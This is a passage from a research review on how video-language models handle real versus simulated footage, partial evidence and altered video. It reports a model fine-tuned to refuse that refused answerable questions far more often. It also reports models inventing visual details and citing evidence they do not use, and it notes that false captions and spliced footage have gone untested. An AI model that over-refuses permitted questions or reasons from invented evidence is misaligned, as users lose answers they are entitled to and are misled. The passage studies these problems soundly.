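Training longer at a high learning rate, which makes the model change more at each step, improved results on simulated clips but worsened them on real clips. The table shows three of the settings that He and colleagues tried.

| Learning rate | Passes through the training questions | Simulated clips | Real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | Half | 85.7% | 77.8% |
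| 0.0003 | Two | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| 0.00001 | Two | 87.3% | 81.8% |

The last two models are almost equally accurate on simulated clips but differ by 6.8 points on real footage, and one is worse than the untrained model. A developer with only simulated clips could easily choose the wrong one. A small validation set of real footage, separate from the final test, would reveal the problem.

He and colleagues also shifted accuracy between easy and hard questions without changing the model's weights, by adding learned numbers to its internal activations. An adjustable setting favoured either first-level or third-level questions. On real footage, moving it from the third-level end of its range to the first-level end raised first-level accuracy from 79.7% to 82.4% and lowered third-level accuracy from 73.4% to 72.2%. Overall accuracy changed little, but a company building a driver-assistance system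 might accept less accurate counts of queuing cars if the system missed fewer red lights.

### Teaching a model to guess from partial evidence

The methods above all train or guide a model towards one correct answer. When the evidence is incomplete, a hedged guess or a refusal may be better. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B in two ways and tested it on ClueProbe to see whether training could teach a model to respond this way.

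Both versions used the same data and settings, and differed only in the response they learned for guessable questions, where a visible clue narrows the answer without settling it. One learned to refuse, and the other learned to guess and express uncertainty. This is the best-controlled comparison among these training experiments, because extra practice or different videos can't explain a difference between the two versions.

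The table shows results under the three-way prompt, which allows an answer, a guess or a refusal. A third version learned to guess under both this prompt and the plain one.

| Version | Answerable: correct | Guessable: appropriate guess | Guessable: refused | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 89.3% | 1.6% | 51.3% | 86.8% |
| Trained to refuse | 79.9% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 99.2% |
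| Trained to guess | 84.4% | 40.4% | 30.8% | 87.3% |
| Trained to guess, both prompts | 88.0% | 50.2% | 17.5% | 80.2% |

Training the model to refuse made it reject about 92% of guessable questions, but also raised its refusals of answerable ones from 2.7% to 15.7%. Training it to guess raised appropriate guesses from 1.6% to 40.4% without increasing its refusals of answerable questions. The version trained with both prompts reached 50.2%, about the same as GPT-6.1 Terra without special training.

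The gain depends on whether the prompt lists the acceptable kinds of response. Under the plain prompt, which does not list them, the version trained to guess guessed appropriately on only 11.7% of guessable questions. Training with both prompts raised this to 37.9%. The plain prompt is closer to ordinary use, since users rarely list acceptable kinds of response when they ask a question.

Training the model to guess also lowered its share of correct answers on answerable questions, from 89.3% to 84.4% under the three-way prompt. Since refusals didn't increase, the model must have given more wrong answers or hedged some that it should have stated plainly. It also speculated more about causes. On unanswerable questions about why something happened, refusals fell from 70.7% to 41.3%. A shop manager who asked why the man took the bottle might get a guess about his motive that nothing in the footage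 supports.

### Rewarding reasoning that fits the footage

Training can also reward a model for reasoning from what the video shows. In *When Thinking Drifts*, Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025) found that writing out reasoning often made video models less accurate, because the models invented visual details and then relied on them. They trained a model called Video-VER with a "visual evidence reward" for reasoning grounded in the video, in addition to rewarding correct answers.

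Zhu, Liang and colleagues planted false details in models' reasoning and found that the models almost never corrected them. A reward for mentioning visual evidence targets this weakness, but whether it would help with false captions depends on what counts as visual evidence. In *VisualTrust*, most of the reasoning behind switched answers cited the caption, which was visible in the picture. The reward could reinforce that mistake unless it separates added text from the recorded scene.

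A model may describe the right evidence in its reasoning without using that evidence to answer. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy found that covering the regions a model had cited barely changed its answers on everyday videos. The same test would show whether a model trained with an evidence reward depends more on the evidence it describes.

Luo and colleagues evaluated Video-VER on ten video benchmarks. Higher accuracy on such benchmarks would not by itself show that the model's answers change less when someone alters the footage.

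### Alterations missing from the tests

The tests of ROVA, Robust-TO and the GRAPE-Bench models cover poor picture quality and blocked views, while ClueProbe covers natural gaps in the evidence. None of these papers reports how its improved system responds to false captions, faulty subtitles, adversarial noise, spliced footage or reversed frames. ROVA shuffles frames during training, but the paper doesn't measure whether the trained model still responds to frame order.

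Robust-TO could even be more vulnerable to false captions than an ordinary model. Large, clear letters add sharp edges to a frame, which lowers its disturbance score, and the system's text reader would probably give the caption's text a high confidence score. He, Choi and Yoon acknowledge that an attacker could design changes that still get good quality scores. An attacker who cut footage wouldn't need to design such changes, because every remaining frame could be perfectly sharp.

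The closest evidence on missing footage comes from ClueProbe's unanswerable questions about events before or after a clip. Training to guess raised refusals on these from 77.3% to 85.9% under the three-way prompt. But the wording of these questions usually refers to a time outside the clip. If someone removes two seconds from the middle of the shop recording, the question "Did the man put the bottle in his bag?" contains no hint that the relevant footage is missing.
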